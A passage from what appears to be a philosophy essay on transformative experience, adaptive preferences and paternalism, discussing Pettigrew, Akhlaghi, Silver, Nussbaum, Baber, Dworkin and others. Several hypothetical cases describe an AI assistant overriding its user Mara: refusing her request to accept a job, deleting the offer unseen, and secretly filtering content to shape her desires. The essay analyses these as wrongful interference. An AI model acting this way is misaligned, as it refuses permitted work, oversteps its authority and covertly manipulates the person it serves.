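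Few philosophers have accepted this proposal, and Villiger lists the main objections. If the unknown quality of life in Mongolia can outweigh the salary, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value lies in how the discovery feels, Mara can't know it in advance. If it lies elsewhere, it is among the considerations Paul thinks the unknown can outweigh. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between Mongolia and parenthood, because both would be discoveries.

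*Choosing to be changed* adds that discovery is often a poor reason to choose such an experience when other people are involved, as with having a child. Its main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she already values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a good reason to go, whatever it turns out to be like.

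Julia wants to help before she leaves, and Mara wants to find out before she does. This matters to anyone who might stop them, because keeping either at home would frustrate a desire she already has, as well as prevent any she would have formed later.

### Revealing a taste and creating one

If Mara ends up loving the Mongolian steppe, living there may have given her a taste for open country, or she may always have had that taste and only now discovered it. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the reverse at ninety. We could say that this person's preferences have changed, or that they have always preferred whatever gives them the most physical pleasure and only their body has changed. Some economists have tried to explain all changes of preference in the second way. Pettigrew doubts that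 this works for someone who prefers to be childless, adopts, and then prefers to be a parent, because it is hard to name anything that the person wanted throughout.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models the simpler case, in which tastes never change but people have to discover them. A consumer estimates how much she likes each good from how much she enjoyed past combinations of goods, and a provider chooses the combinations. The provider can choose them so that she never learns her tastes. Suppose Mara believes she would rate documentaries at 5 and thrillers at 7, but her true ratings are 8 and 4. If a streaming service only ever gives her an evening with one of each, she expects 5 + 7 = 12 and, on average, gets 8 + 4 = 12, so she has no reason to revise either belief. A single evening of only documentaries would start to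 correct her.

The provider must know both Mara's real tastes and her mistakes to design such a combination. But Della Lena and colleagues find that a provider who knows neither can still slow her learning by offering more of the combinations that already make up most of her history.

In a sense, Mara already prefers documentaries, and the streaming service keeps her from finding out. That could count as a loss even on the reactive view, because the taste is already hers. But if watching documentaries would instead have created the taste, the reactive view gives no reason to regret that she never saw one.

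In practice it is difficult to tell whether someone has discovered a taste or acquired one. The consumers in the model have fixed underlying tastes, yet they sometimes change their minds or contradict themselves, as people do when they make up their preferences on the spot. Watching Mara change her mind about documentaries therefore would not show which had happened. Someone who defends a filter by saying that it only prevents new desires from forming will rarely be able to prove it.

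### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tackles the question of which values to use. He treats a person as a series of selves, who may want different things, and compares the self who has to decide now to someone choosing on behalf of a group. That self should take account of what the others want. For each way her life might go, Mara takes the value that she places on that life at each point within it, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results:

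U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Each U is the value one self places on that life, and each α is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If Mara is unsure how things will turn out, she multiplies the score of each possible life by how likely she now thinks it is, and adds up the products. She does not average her beliefs across selves, because her current beliefs should already reflect all her evidence. Her past and future values are not evidence about some further fact, so she has to weigh them separately.

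Suppose Mara now values staying at 10 and going at 4. If she goes, she will come to value going at 12. If she stays, her values will not change. Let w be the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her future self.

| Option | Value to Mara now | Value to Mara later, if she takes it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10w + 10(1 − w) = 10 |
| Go | 4 | 12 | 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w |

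Going scores higher than staying only if 12 − 8w is greater than 10, so w must be below 0.25 and her future self's weight must be above 0.75. If both selves count equally, going scores 8 and she should stay. If only her present self counts, going scores 4, and the answer matches the reactive view.

The formula leaves out what Mara would think of her old life if she went to Mongolia. She might look back on it with horror and rate it at 1, but that rating does not count against staying, because if she stays, the self who would feel that horror never exists.

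Uncertainty makes going harder to justify. Suppose Mara gives her future self a weight of 0.9 but thinks she might hate Mongolia and value it at only 2. Going scores 0.4 + 10.8 = 11.2 if she likes it and 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 if she hates it. Going beats staying only if the chance that she likes it is above about 87%.

Past selves can count too. Suppose that at twenty Mara longed to leave, and valued going at 15 and staying at 5. If she gives that self a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each, going (assuming it works out) scores 3 + 1.6 + 4.8 = 9.4 and staying scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so going comes out ahead because of an ambition she no longer has.

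The decision therefore depends mostly on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves people a lot of freedom in choosing them. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew holds that a person should normally give every self some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices or a future self whom the decision will affect heavily. A self with morally abhorrent values can get none. Within those limits, Mara may favour the selves who resemble her or treat them all alike, so two people with exactly her values could use the formula correctly and make opposite choices.

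The method also requires a common scale for different selves. If Mara says 4 now and 12 later, the average is meaningful only if the 12 represents three times as much as the 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul doubts that such comparisons are reliable and objects to treating one's future self as if she were another person.

The answer can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the only outcomes are becoming her parent and not becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If we also distinguish between Sophie turning out an introvert and turning out an extrovert, adopting scores 0, although the parent's underlying values are the same. The score drops because the parent comes to value whichever kind of child the evidence points to, so if the evidence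 is misleading, some later selves strongly dislike what Sophie is really like. Pettigrew responds that we should describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about. That seems right in principle, but it is hard for Mara to do, and harder for anyone deciding for her.

### Who may set the weights

Even if the assistant knows all of Mara's present and future values, it can't tell from the numbers 10, 4 and 12 whether she should go. Going is the better option if her future self gets a weight of 0.8, but not if the weight is 0.6. If the assistant picks the weight, it is in effect deciding for her how she will live.

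Pettigrew considers this problem for governments that nudge people by changing how a choice looks without removing any options. He thinks it isn't enough for people to be glad of the nudge afterwards, since the nudge may have made them glad. The nudge must be the best option according to the person's own weights, both before and after it. A government can look for evidence of those weights in people's statements and past choices. If Mara says she doesn't recognise herself in the woman she would become, she probably gives that woman little weight.

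Even a little weight on a person's future preferences may be enough to justify a nudge. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man values remaining childless at 12 and becoming a parent at 8, but would value being a parent at 128 if he adopted. He gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4. Adopting then scores 6 + 32 = 38, compared with 12 for remaining childless, so the government may nudge him to adopt against his present preference. With these values, it could do so whenever his future self had a weight of more than 1/30. Since he is supposed to give that self some weight, a strong enough future preference will nearly always outweigh his present one.

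Many people have never thought about such weights. Pettigrew would allow a nudge towards what they would choose if they did, and accepts statistical evidence of that choice. If nearly everyone given the choice prefers an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain, we don't deny someone's freedom by expecting the same of them. He rejects nudges towards goals that people would not have set for themselves, because he thinks nobody with great power over people's lives should be able to shape what they want. He thinks autonomy can't explain this objection, at least if autonomy only requires people to endorse their goals on reflection, because a successful nudge would produce that endorsement too. His objection applies to governments, and would seem to apply to an assistant that controls everything Mara sees.

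So a third party may estimate the weights Mara has or would choose, but may not choose them for her. Even if the estimate is good, it is unclear whether anyone should act on it when she could make the decision herself.

### A right to find out who one will become

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when it is permissible to try to stop someone else from making a transformative choice. In one of his cases, Adam is thinking of becoming a parent and his brother Charlie is thinking of trying to stop him. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation.

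Perhaps Charlie may interfere if and only if the experience would change Adam for the worse. Akhlaghi objects that in many such cases nobody can know this beforehand. Charlie may have felt love when he held his baby, but Adam might feel fear and resentment. Interference is still sometimes permissible. We may obviously stop someone who wants to find out what it is like to go on a killing spree, even though we don't know what it would be like for them.

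Akhlaghi rejects the view that Charlie may interfere exactly when it is in Adam's best interests, and the view that he may interfere exactly when becoming a parent would not maximise Adam's expected utility. Akhlaghi argues that Adam's interests and utilities after the choice depend on what it will be like for him, which neither brother can know. Even if they did know, they would have to decide whether the present Adam or the future one should count. To act permissibly, we also need some reason to believe that the conditions for acting are met. If nobody can have such a reason, both views imply that we may never interfere, which the killing spree example shows to be false.

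Evidence that people can predict such experiences fairly well counts against the claim about ignorance. Charlie may know his brother well, and know how similar men have fared as fathers. He won't be certain, but expected utility theory was designed for choices made under uncertainty. It is harder to answer the question of whether Adam's preferences before the experience or those after it should count.

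Akhlaghi tries to avoid both problems with a right he calls revelatory autonomy, the right to decide for oneself whether to discover, by making a transformative choice, how one's life will go and who one will become. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so Charlie does not have to weigh the present Adam against the future one. He also does not have to predict how fatherhood would turn out. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of "self-making". Adam cannot control who he will become, but he can control whether he finds out, and this makes him partly responsible for creating the person he becomes.

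The right gives everyone else a duty not to interfere, but interference is permissible when other moral considerations outweigh the right. For example, the lives of a killer's victims outweigh the killer's interest in self-discovery. If someone wants to have their body cut off below the waist just to find out what that is like, their friends' reasons to protect them from gratuitous harm outweigh the right. The right is also stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so keeping a person from university requires much more justification than keeping them from their first cheeseburger.

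On this view, even a good argument can infringe the right. Persuasion respects Adam's ability to reason, but Akhlaghi thinks it can still fail to respect his authority over this decision. Charlie might press his case too forcefully or before Adam has had a chance to think, or he might speak as though he knew what fatherhood would be like for Adam. By the same standard, a friend who tells Mara that she would be miserable in Mongolia claims to know something that nobody knows. If the friend tells her instead that the school has not paid its teachers since March, she seems to have no grounds to object. It also matters whether she asked for advice.

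### The case against the right

Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject nearly every part of this account. They point out that Akhlaghi gives little argument for the right beyond calling it highly plausible and linking it to self-making. He gives no separate argument for the duty, which he treats as following from the right.

They also argue that the right requires at least as much knowledge as the answers it was meant to replace, and explains no better when interference is permissible. The objection is serious because friends of the person who wants to lose half their body can't say that the harm outweighs the right without judging that the loss would be a harm, and they can't know what it would be like or how the person would value it afterwards. A defender could reply that some harms are obvious without that knowledge. But then Charlie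 could sometimes know that a choice was against Adam's interests, and the best-interests answer would no longer fail for lack of knowledge.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald's other main objection is that the right, on its most plausible reading, can't apply to a wide range of transformative choices, yet would apply to many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. The killing spree seems to illustrate the first problem. Akhlaghi has to say that the killer has a right to discover who he would become by killing people, and that the victims' lives outweigh it. It is more natural to say that he never had that right. As for the second problem, Mara would probably resent it just as much if someone stopped her from taking a similar job in the next town, where she would expect to remain the same person. If she has a right to decide about that job too, transformation may not explain the right.

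The critics still agree that interfering in other people's transformative choices, even by argument, is justified much less often than we usually think, but they don't believe we need a new right to explain this. That seems reasonable. Ordinary respect for people's decisions and modesty about what we can predict for them already give Charlie good reason to be careful, though they don't explain why this decision should matter more to Adam than his others. The value of self-making helps explain that, whether or not it supports a separate right.

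### A right to stay the same

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, is inclined to accept Akhlaghi's right and does not discuss the objections of Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald. He adds a counterpart, self-affirmative autonomy, which is the right to affirm who one has been by declining to make a transformative choice. This right would protect Mara from people who pressure her to leave home, just as Akhlaghi's would protect her from people who try to keep her there.

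Silver begins with *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor learns that her future son will save humanity from machines. He changes the story so that a man from the future demands that she become pregnant. Perhaps she ought to, given the stakes, but demanding it still seems to wrong her. A less dramatic example is Samuel, a strong student of seventeen who has enough credits to skip his last year of school. His parents may make him attend school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by forcing him to start university a year early, even if this made him happier.

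Silver argues that a right to carry out existing plans doesn't explain these reactions, because forcing university on a young adult who had no other plans would also seem wrong. The person is entitled to preserve a whole outlook, including values and priorities that may not yet have led to any plan.

Like Akhlaghi, Silver bases the right on self-authorship, but he gives self-authorship a larger role. He thinks people need some history of shaping themselves to have values of their own, rather than just urges that move them. The right therefore requires that someone has been autonomous for some time, but not that they have made a success of their life. Silver accepts that people who have only just become autonomous lack it. This is awkward, since adolescents are among the people whom others most often try to change.

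People can also lose the right. Someone who routinely bullies others can't complain that reform would change who he is. Silver applies the same idea to moral demands. Giving away most of one's income, or choosing a career for the good it does, might change a person's values as well as costing her money. If so, morality may require her to give up a right, and perhaps to break a duty of self-respect. She may still have to comply, but Silver thinks we should acknowledge what she gives up.

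Silver's argument gives people who oppose creating desires a reason that does not depend on welfare. Suppose Mara would be much happier in Mongolia, and the assistant arranges things so that she has little choice but to go. The assistant has probably done her a favour on the proactive view, but on Silver's view it may still have wronged her, because it was up to her whether to remain as she was.

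### When the choice never comes up

Suppose Mara reads the school's offer and asks the assistant to accept it. If the assistant refuses, and she has no other way to reply, it overrides her wish to go and her wish to decide for herself, so she can object at once. Even if she were still undecided about going, blocking the move would override her wish to decide. The refusal also prevents her from forming the preferences she would have developed in Mongolia.

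Now suppose the assistant deletes the offer before she sees it. She has no wish to take the job, because she doesn't know it exists. She may have a general desire to make her own decisions, which the deletion would frustrate without her knowing. But she has no particular wish about Mongolia for the assistant to override, and the later desires never form.

Akhlaghi's right may not cover this case. He describes it as a right to make choices "that we are confronted with at a given time", and Mara was never confronted with this one. On a strict reading, the assistant would infringe her right by arguing too forcefully about the offer, but not by deleting it. That reading can't fit the right's purpose. If the right is meant to let people take part in making themselves, then deleting the offer leaves Mara less able to do that than any argument would.

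A broader reading covers too much. If Mara had a right to face every transformative choice she could have faced, then everyone who failed to tell her about a job, a religion or a possible husband would infringe it. A more sensible reading would cover only choices that were already on their way to her. On that reading, the assistant would have infringed her right by intercepting the school's letter, but a neighbour who knew about the job and never thought to mention it would not have.

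This reading also makes it easier to show that the assistant interfered. We can show that it took a choice away from Mara just by knowing that the letter would have arrived. We don't need to know what she would otherwise have come to want, as we would to show that a betting filter prevented a desire. Whether she would have accepted the job doesn't matter, because she would have exercised a right either way. If she had turned it down, she would have affirmed her life at home, which is what Silver's right protects. Without the letter, she goes on living there without having chosen that life over an alternative.

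A single betting advertisement is closer to Akhlaghi's cheeseburger than to the letter from Mongolia. But small steps can add up to a transformation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner after it is transformative, but decades later the relationship may have changed everything the person cares about. Similarly, a filter that removes minor invitations one at a time may never hide a choice large enough for either right to matter much, but over ten years it could do as much to determine what Mara wants as deleting the letter did.

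## Desires shaped by narrowed options

Poverty, custom and law can limit what people want, often without anyone intending it. If every girl in a village leaves school at twelve, a girl who grows up there may never want to be a doctor, so nobody has to stop her from becoming one. Philosophers call a preference formed in response to restricted options an adaptive preference. Many think something has gone wrong when a person is content for this reason, but they disagree about what has gone wrong, and a few think the category explains nothing.

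### How wants shrink to fit

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term, and his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox. The fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour. He stops wanting them and so feels no frustration. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) tells the fable with a sequel, in which the grapes come within reach and the fox jumps for them after all.

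Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans every university that teaches medicine. Bob then comes to prefer farming. Costella defines a preference as adaptive when a person loses the option they liked best and, because of this, comes to rank the best remaining option above the one they lost.

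The fox and Bob both lose a desire they used to have, so their cases involve removing a preference. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's best-known example is closer to preventing one. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, and according to Nussbaum she "didn't waste time yearning for another way". If she never wanted a promotion, the kiln owner had no such desire to override.

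Cases like this are awkward for anyone who measures welfare by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones. By that measure, Mara's filter was for the better if the assistant was going to refuse her bets anyway, and it is likewise better to keep Jayamma from wanting a promotion that the owner won't give her. Offering her a promotion she doesn't want would count for nothing. The philosopher Serene Khader objects that a development agency guided by such a theory would have to satisfy wants that bad circumstances have deformed.

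Theories that measure freedom by people's preferences have a similar problem, which Costella illustrates with a ranking by the economists Puppe and Xu. To compare two sets of options, we pool them, pick out Bob's favourites from the pool, and count how many of those each set contains. Bob could be a doctor or a farmer before the ban, but only a farmer after it. He originally preferred medicine, so the old set scores 1 and the new set scores 0. Once he prefers farming, both sets score 1, and the ban seems not to have reduced his freedom.

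One solution is to replace Bob's actual preferences with those it would be reasonable for him to have, but people disagree about which those are. Costella keeps his actual preferences and asks what each option contributes to his ability to express himself. Bob's choice of job can show what he cares about only if he could have chosen something else. The ban took away the alternative, so he lost something even if he is now a happy farmer. This explains the loss without criticizing his love of farming.

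### A change behind one's back

Elster does find fault with how the fox changed his mind. The fox stopped wanting the grapes through a causal process he was unaware of, not by his own decision. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit what they can have. A runner with a ruined knee who develops a love of chess on purpose has adjusted to her limits as much as the fox did, but she knows what she is doing and why.

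The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster didn't fully explain why. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), he argues that the problem is covert influence, meaning influence that works only if the person is unaware of it. If the fox realised that he thought the grapes were sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on thinking so, whereas the runner can know exactly where her love of chess came from and still love it. A preference that depends on a person not knowing where it came from is not one that person has decided on for themselves.

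Colburn's account suggests a practical test: tell people why they have a desire and see whether they keep it. The test also works for Mara. If she stays uninterested in betting after learning about the filter, her lack of interest did not depend on not knowing about it.

But Jayamma may well pass this test. In Nussbaum's description, she knew that she couldn't change her situation and didn't bother to get upset about it, so she seems to understand why she doesn't complain. If so, neither Elster nor Colburn can say that anything is wrong with her attitude, even though conditions at the kiln are very bad. Their accounts also cover many harmless changes. For example, people often lose interest in unavailable careers without noticing why, and few of them need help.

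### Flourishing and the options on offer

Nussbaum looks instead at what people are able to do and be. She thinks a just society guarantees everyone certain capabilities, such as being able to stay healthy, get an education and take part in politics. Jayamma is entitled to them whether or not she wants them, so her contentment doesn't excuse their absence. Nussbaum does not require anyone to use a capability, so someone who has enough food may still fast.

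Khader also starts from flourishing. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she is concerned with preferences that are not only inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing but also formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that the person would probably give up in better conditions. A woman who eats last and least because her family expects it may have such a preference. If she would still eat least when food was plentiful and nobody expected it of her, Khader would treat the preference as really hers.

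That last condition is hard to explain by flourishing alone, because the woman would be just as hungry either way. The important difference seems to be that she had a real alternative and turned it down, which is a matter of autonomy.

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo bases her account on autonomy, and holds that someone has a preference autonomously only if they had good alternatives. The preference can be for anything. Two women may both want to spend their lives keeping house, though one could have trained as a nurse and the other could only have begged. Terlazzo can say that the second woman's circumstances limited her autonomy without criticizing keeping house.

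This account has drawbacks as well. It implies that someone who grew up on a remote farm with no other prospects, and who is healthy and enjoys the work, lacks autonomy just as a starving labourer does, though only the labourer seems to need help urgently. We could require both a lack of alternatives and a threat to flourishing before anyone steps in. We would also have to specify what counts as having an alternative. A severely depressed man could in principle go to a clinic down the road, but he may be unable to take the idea seriously.

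Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes accounts meant to explain what is good for a person from those meant to help reduce oppression. This distinction helps explain why the disagreements last. An aid agency needs a rule that identifies people who lack something important and can tolerate some odd results, but a theory of well-being also has to be right about the contented farmer.

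### Two sceptical replies

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, denies that adaptation explains what is wrong in any of these cases. If a preference is troubling, something else makes it so. Suppose one man gives up hope of becoming a violinist and comes to love fishing, while another gives up hope of a decent employer and comes to accept beatings. Both have adapted, but only the second case is alarming. A third man accepts beatings although he has always had better jobs to choose from. His case is alarming too, though he hasn't adapted to anything. The beatings seem to explain our reaction to the second and third cases.

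*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies that adaptation sometimes involves its own error, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. Bob might always have said that he wanted useful work, meaning curing the sick. After the ban, he says that he prefers farming because it is useful work, now meaning growing food. He seems to have reached a new conclusion from his old reason, but he has replaced that reason with a different one.

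This would identify something wrong with some adaptive preferences, whatever they are preferences for. But Bob can make the mistake only because he had an earlier preference and a reason for it. A girl who never wanted to be a doctor has no earlier reason to reinterpret. Dorsey's challenge is therefore harder to answer when narrow options prevented a desire from forming than when they removed one.

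Baber accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks they are much rarer than philosophers suppose, because most deprived people don't prefer their condition. On her account, someone prefers one thing to another if they are disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, even if they feel no longing for it. The fox in the sour grapes fable therefore preferred grapes all along, as his jump for them showed.

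Baber gives Jayamma the following ranking:

1. A better job and no frustration.
2. Her present job and no frustration.
3. Her present job and frustration.

Jayamma can't get the first, so she sensibly settles for the second. She judges her chances by what has happened to women like her. Baber compares this to her own dieting. She has trained herself not to crave bread and cheese, but she would be better off if she could eat them without gaining weight. Losing the craving spares her some frustration, but her preference for cheese remains unsatisfied. Similarly, Jayamma is better off calm than pointlessly angry, but she would be better off still with a better job.

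If this is right, counting preferences doesn't favour leaving Jayamma where she is, because she already has a preference that her circumstances frustrate. Baber accuses Nussbaum of speculating about what Jayamma thinks of her rights, since Nussbaum never discussed the question with her. But Baber is also guessing when she says that Jayamma "would jump at" a better job. They agree about how Jayamma behaved, but her behaviour fits either reading, so we would learn more from how she responded to a real offer of a better job.

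Baber's definition also moves the boundary between preventing and overriding. In one of her examples, a student chooses Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit, which she would have chosen had she known about it. According to Baber, the student already prefers Sanskrit. Someone who hides the Sanskrit course from her is therefore keeping her from satisfying a preference, not preventing one from forming. Mara's betting filter would do the same if accurate information about betting were enough to make her choose to bet. If she would choose to bet only after being influenced by months of advertising, the filter would still be preventing a preference.

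### Whether a bad origin discredits a desire

Suppose a woman grew up too poor to eat anything but millet porridge and now likes it better than anything else. It would be odd to tell her that porridge does her no good because she learned to like it in hardship. Lemaire (2020) defends this reaction in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*. Some theorists who tie well-being to people's attitudes count only the attitudes people would have under ideal conditions, such as full autonomy, which excludes preferences formed under oppression. Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace such preferences in this way.

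But Lemaire also argues that the well-being of people who have adapted can involve more than getting what they have adapted to. People who seem to have no desire for something may often already want what it would bring them. A woman who has never thought of asking for clean water probably wants her children to be healthy, and a well would satisfy that desire even if she has no desire for a well.

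A desire can be worth satisfying even if it is poor evidence of what the person would have wanted with more options. Her love of porridge is an excellent reason to serve it to her. But we can tell little from it about what she would have liked if her parents had been able to afford rice, so it is no reason to keep other children on porridge.

### At ten and at seventy

Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Before an experience that would give a person an adaptive preference, she may be better off having a different experience that would not. Once she has the preference, however, what she prefers may be better for her than the alternatives.

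In a hypothetical village, women work only at home. If nothing changes, a ten-year-old girl there will grow up to want that life, and it will be worth 6 to her. If a weaving cooperative opens, she will come to want a trade, which will be worth 9 to her. Her grandmother has kept house for fifty years and is proud of it. Life at home is worth 6 to the grandmother, and working at a loom would now be worth 2.

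Growing into the life at home is the worse prospect for the girl, by 3, while that same life is the better option for the grandmother, by 4. When the grandmother was ten, though, the numbers might have been the same for her as they are for the girl. She may therefore have lost something in childhood that nobody can give her now, because it would no longer be worth as much to her.

The argument about the girl depends on the proactive view, that satisfied desires add something to a life. On antifrustrationism, both of her possible lives score 0 so long as she gets everything she comes to want, so the cooperative makes no difference. The reactive view counts only what she wants already, so it gives little reason to prefer either life for a ten-year-old who has no wishes about work. People who hold either of these last two views can still object to a village without a cooperative, but they would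 need a reason other than the desires the girl will never have, such as that she might be ill more often or have no way to leave a violent husband.

If only the preferences a person ends up with counted, anyone who got to a child early enough could escape criticism. They could narrow her options, wait until she liked what was left, and then say correctly that it was best for her. The grandmother's contentment is a reason to leave her life alone, but it does not justify narrowing her granddaughter's options.

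In Mara's case, preventing a preference looked gentler than overriding one because it spared her a disappointment. In the grandmother's case, both look bad because one would follow the other. Narrow options kept her from wanting a trade, and a reformer who now forced her out of the house would override the preference she formed instead, which would not make up for the earlier prevention.

### What happens when options widen

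Nussbaum reports an attempt to change people's attitudes in adulthood. In Andhra Pradesh, India, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their physical condition until a government programme tried to raise their awareness. Afterwards they were far more discontented and were petitioning the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

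Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber thinks the women had wanted these things all along and needed to know what was available. Nussbaum's "apparently" suggests that she was partly reconstructing how they had felt before, so her report can't settle the matter. The report does show that such a programme can make people less content. If the government then ignores them, they have gained only a frustrated desire. Raising awareness therefore helps much more when the programme also provides what people lack, such as a pump.

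The evidence about young people is stronger. A 1993 law in India reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), the economists Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents, from 495 villages in West Bengal. They compared ambitions for girls and boys in areas such as schooling, marriage and future work. Among adolescents, the gap in ambitions was 32% smaller in villages required to have a woman leader for two terms than in villages never required to have one. In the two-term villages, the gap in actual schooling disappeared, and girls spent less time on chores.

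Because the law chose the villages at random, the women leaders probably caused the difference. The researchers found no sign that young women's job opportunities had changed, and concluded that the leaders had mainly served as role models. The girls' ambitions grew anyway, which suggests that wants depend partly on what people think is possible. The study can't show whether the girls discovered ambitions they already had or acquired new ones. It also doesn't show that a woman leader would have had the same effect on their grandmothers.

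### Adding options or opposing the preference

Someone who wants to help can widen options before a preference forms or act against it afterwards. The accounts have fairly clear implications for both, even where their defenders don't state them.

| Account | Before the preference settles | Once the person has it | Reply to the charge of disrespect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Widen options, so that necessity does not shape what she wants | Encourage her to reflect; respect desires she has shaped deliberately | The fault lies in a process that can affect anyone |
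| Colburn | Widen options and be open about influences on her | Tell her where the preference came from and let her decide | She gets the facts and keeps the decision |
| Nussbaum | Guarantee the basic capabilities | Go on guaranteeing them, even if she does not ask | Her entitlements do not depend on how well she reasons |
| Khader | Create conditions in which she can flourish | Discuss it with her while improving those conditions | She helps to judge what should change |
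| Terlazzo | Provide good alternatives | Provide them now; a preference she keeps on reflection is her own | The criticism is of her options, not of her way of life |
| Dorsey | Look for some other reason to act | The same | Adapting does not make her preferences suspect |
| Baber | Add options and information | The same, with no need to change her mind | She has been choosing rationally all along |

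All of these accounts can support opening the cooperative, but none justifies forcing the grandmother to work at a loom merely because her preference is adaptive. That would require a further argument that interfering with her for her own good is acceptable.

Critics object that calling a preference adaptive is disrespectful to the person who has it. The label can suggest that she is irrational or doesn't know her own mind, and it gives officials an excuse to ignore people who already have little say. The political philosopher Begon thinks this objection confuses two uses of the term. It can mean a defective preference, which does reflect badly on the person, or a preference that is an unreliable guide to what society owes her. For example, it can be sensible for Jayamma to accept low pay, but her acceptance is still a bad reason to pay her less.

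Begon's distinction protects Nussbaum from the accusation that she must think Jayamma irrational. It helps less against critics who say that respect also requires listening to people's own views about how to live. Khader's approach meets this objection better because the person takes part in the discussion, although an aid worker with money to hand out may find it hard to get a frank answer. Baber's account is the most flattering to the people concerned, but insisting that a woman secretly prefers a paid job would be no more respectful if she says, after seeing the cooperative, that she doesn't.

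*Adaptive Preferences*, a survey in experimental philosophy, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence, and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. Their answers are evidence of how people see a woman in that position, but not of what she wants. She may be staying because the alternative is sleeping in the street, the reason Baber gives in a similar case. A safe place to live would help her then, and it would also help if she has come to accept the abuse, since she could reconsider with somewhere to go.

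Adding options can harm people who have already adapted. The grandmother may want her granddaughter to stay at home as she did, and if the girl joins the cooperative, that wish is frustrated. This makes the grandmother worse off on theories that count every desire, but not on theories that count only desires about one's own life. Anyone who accepts a theory of the first kind has to weigh her loss against what the girl stands to gain. Even then, the grandmother's claim is weak, because satisfying her wish would narrow someone else's options.

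## Paternalism before and after a desire exists

It would be paternalistic for a reformer to force the grandmother to work at a loom for her own good. It would also be paternalistic to refuse to place Mara's bets in order to protect her savings. Keeping Mara from ever wanting to bet may or may not be paternalistic, depending on how the term is defined.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic towards someone if it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because of a belief that it will do them good. Omissions can also count, such as when a doctor does not tell a patient the truth.

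The third condition excludes many of the ways people come to lack a desire. If custom and poverty leave the women of a village no work outside the home, that is not paternalism, because nobody narrowed their options for their benefit. It is also not paternalism if the assistant hides betting advertisements because a chess website has bought the space. Mixed motives are harder to classify. A government that restricts smoking may want to protect both smokers and the people around them, and Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict for such cases.

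### Consent and liberty without a wish

Dworkin introduces paternalism as interference with people "against their will", but his second condition requires only that they have not consented. He points out that someone who doesn't know what is happening neither consents nor refuses. Mara is in that position if the filter is secret. She has no wish to bet, so the filter doesn't oppose one, but it meets the condition because she never agreed to it. If paternalism had to be against her will, the filter would count as paternalism only if it frustrated some other wish, such as a wish to find her own interests.

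An assistant that secretly filters out gambling offers could have asked the user first whether she wanted the filter. Someone who does not yet want to bet can think calmly about whether she would like to become a gambler, and if she agrees to the filter, it is not paternalistic. Once she craves a bet, her answer will be less reliable, so an assistant that filters in secret has less excuse for not asking than one that refuses a bet. This does not apply to everyone, because some people can't consider an offer without feeling tempted by it, and small children can't consider it at all.

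Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. If liberty means being able to do what one wants, Mara has lost none of it. Threats, lies, and withholding information a person has a right to are clear cases of interference, but Dworkin is unsure whether a wife interferes when she hides her sleeping pills from a husband who might kill himself. Mara probably has no right to see betting advertisements. She has a better claim to know that her assistant is deciding what she hears about, so the filter looks more like interference when it is secret.

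Autonomy may cover more than liberty does. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic case against paternalism, thought a person's own way of living was best "because it is his own mode". If someone else has decided which ambitions could occur to Mara, her way of living is less her own, even though nobody has ever stopped her from doing anything.

### No choice to examine

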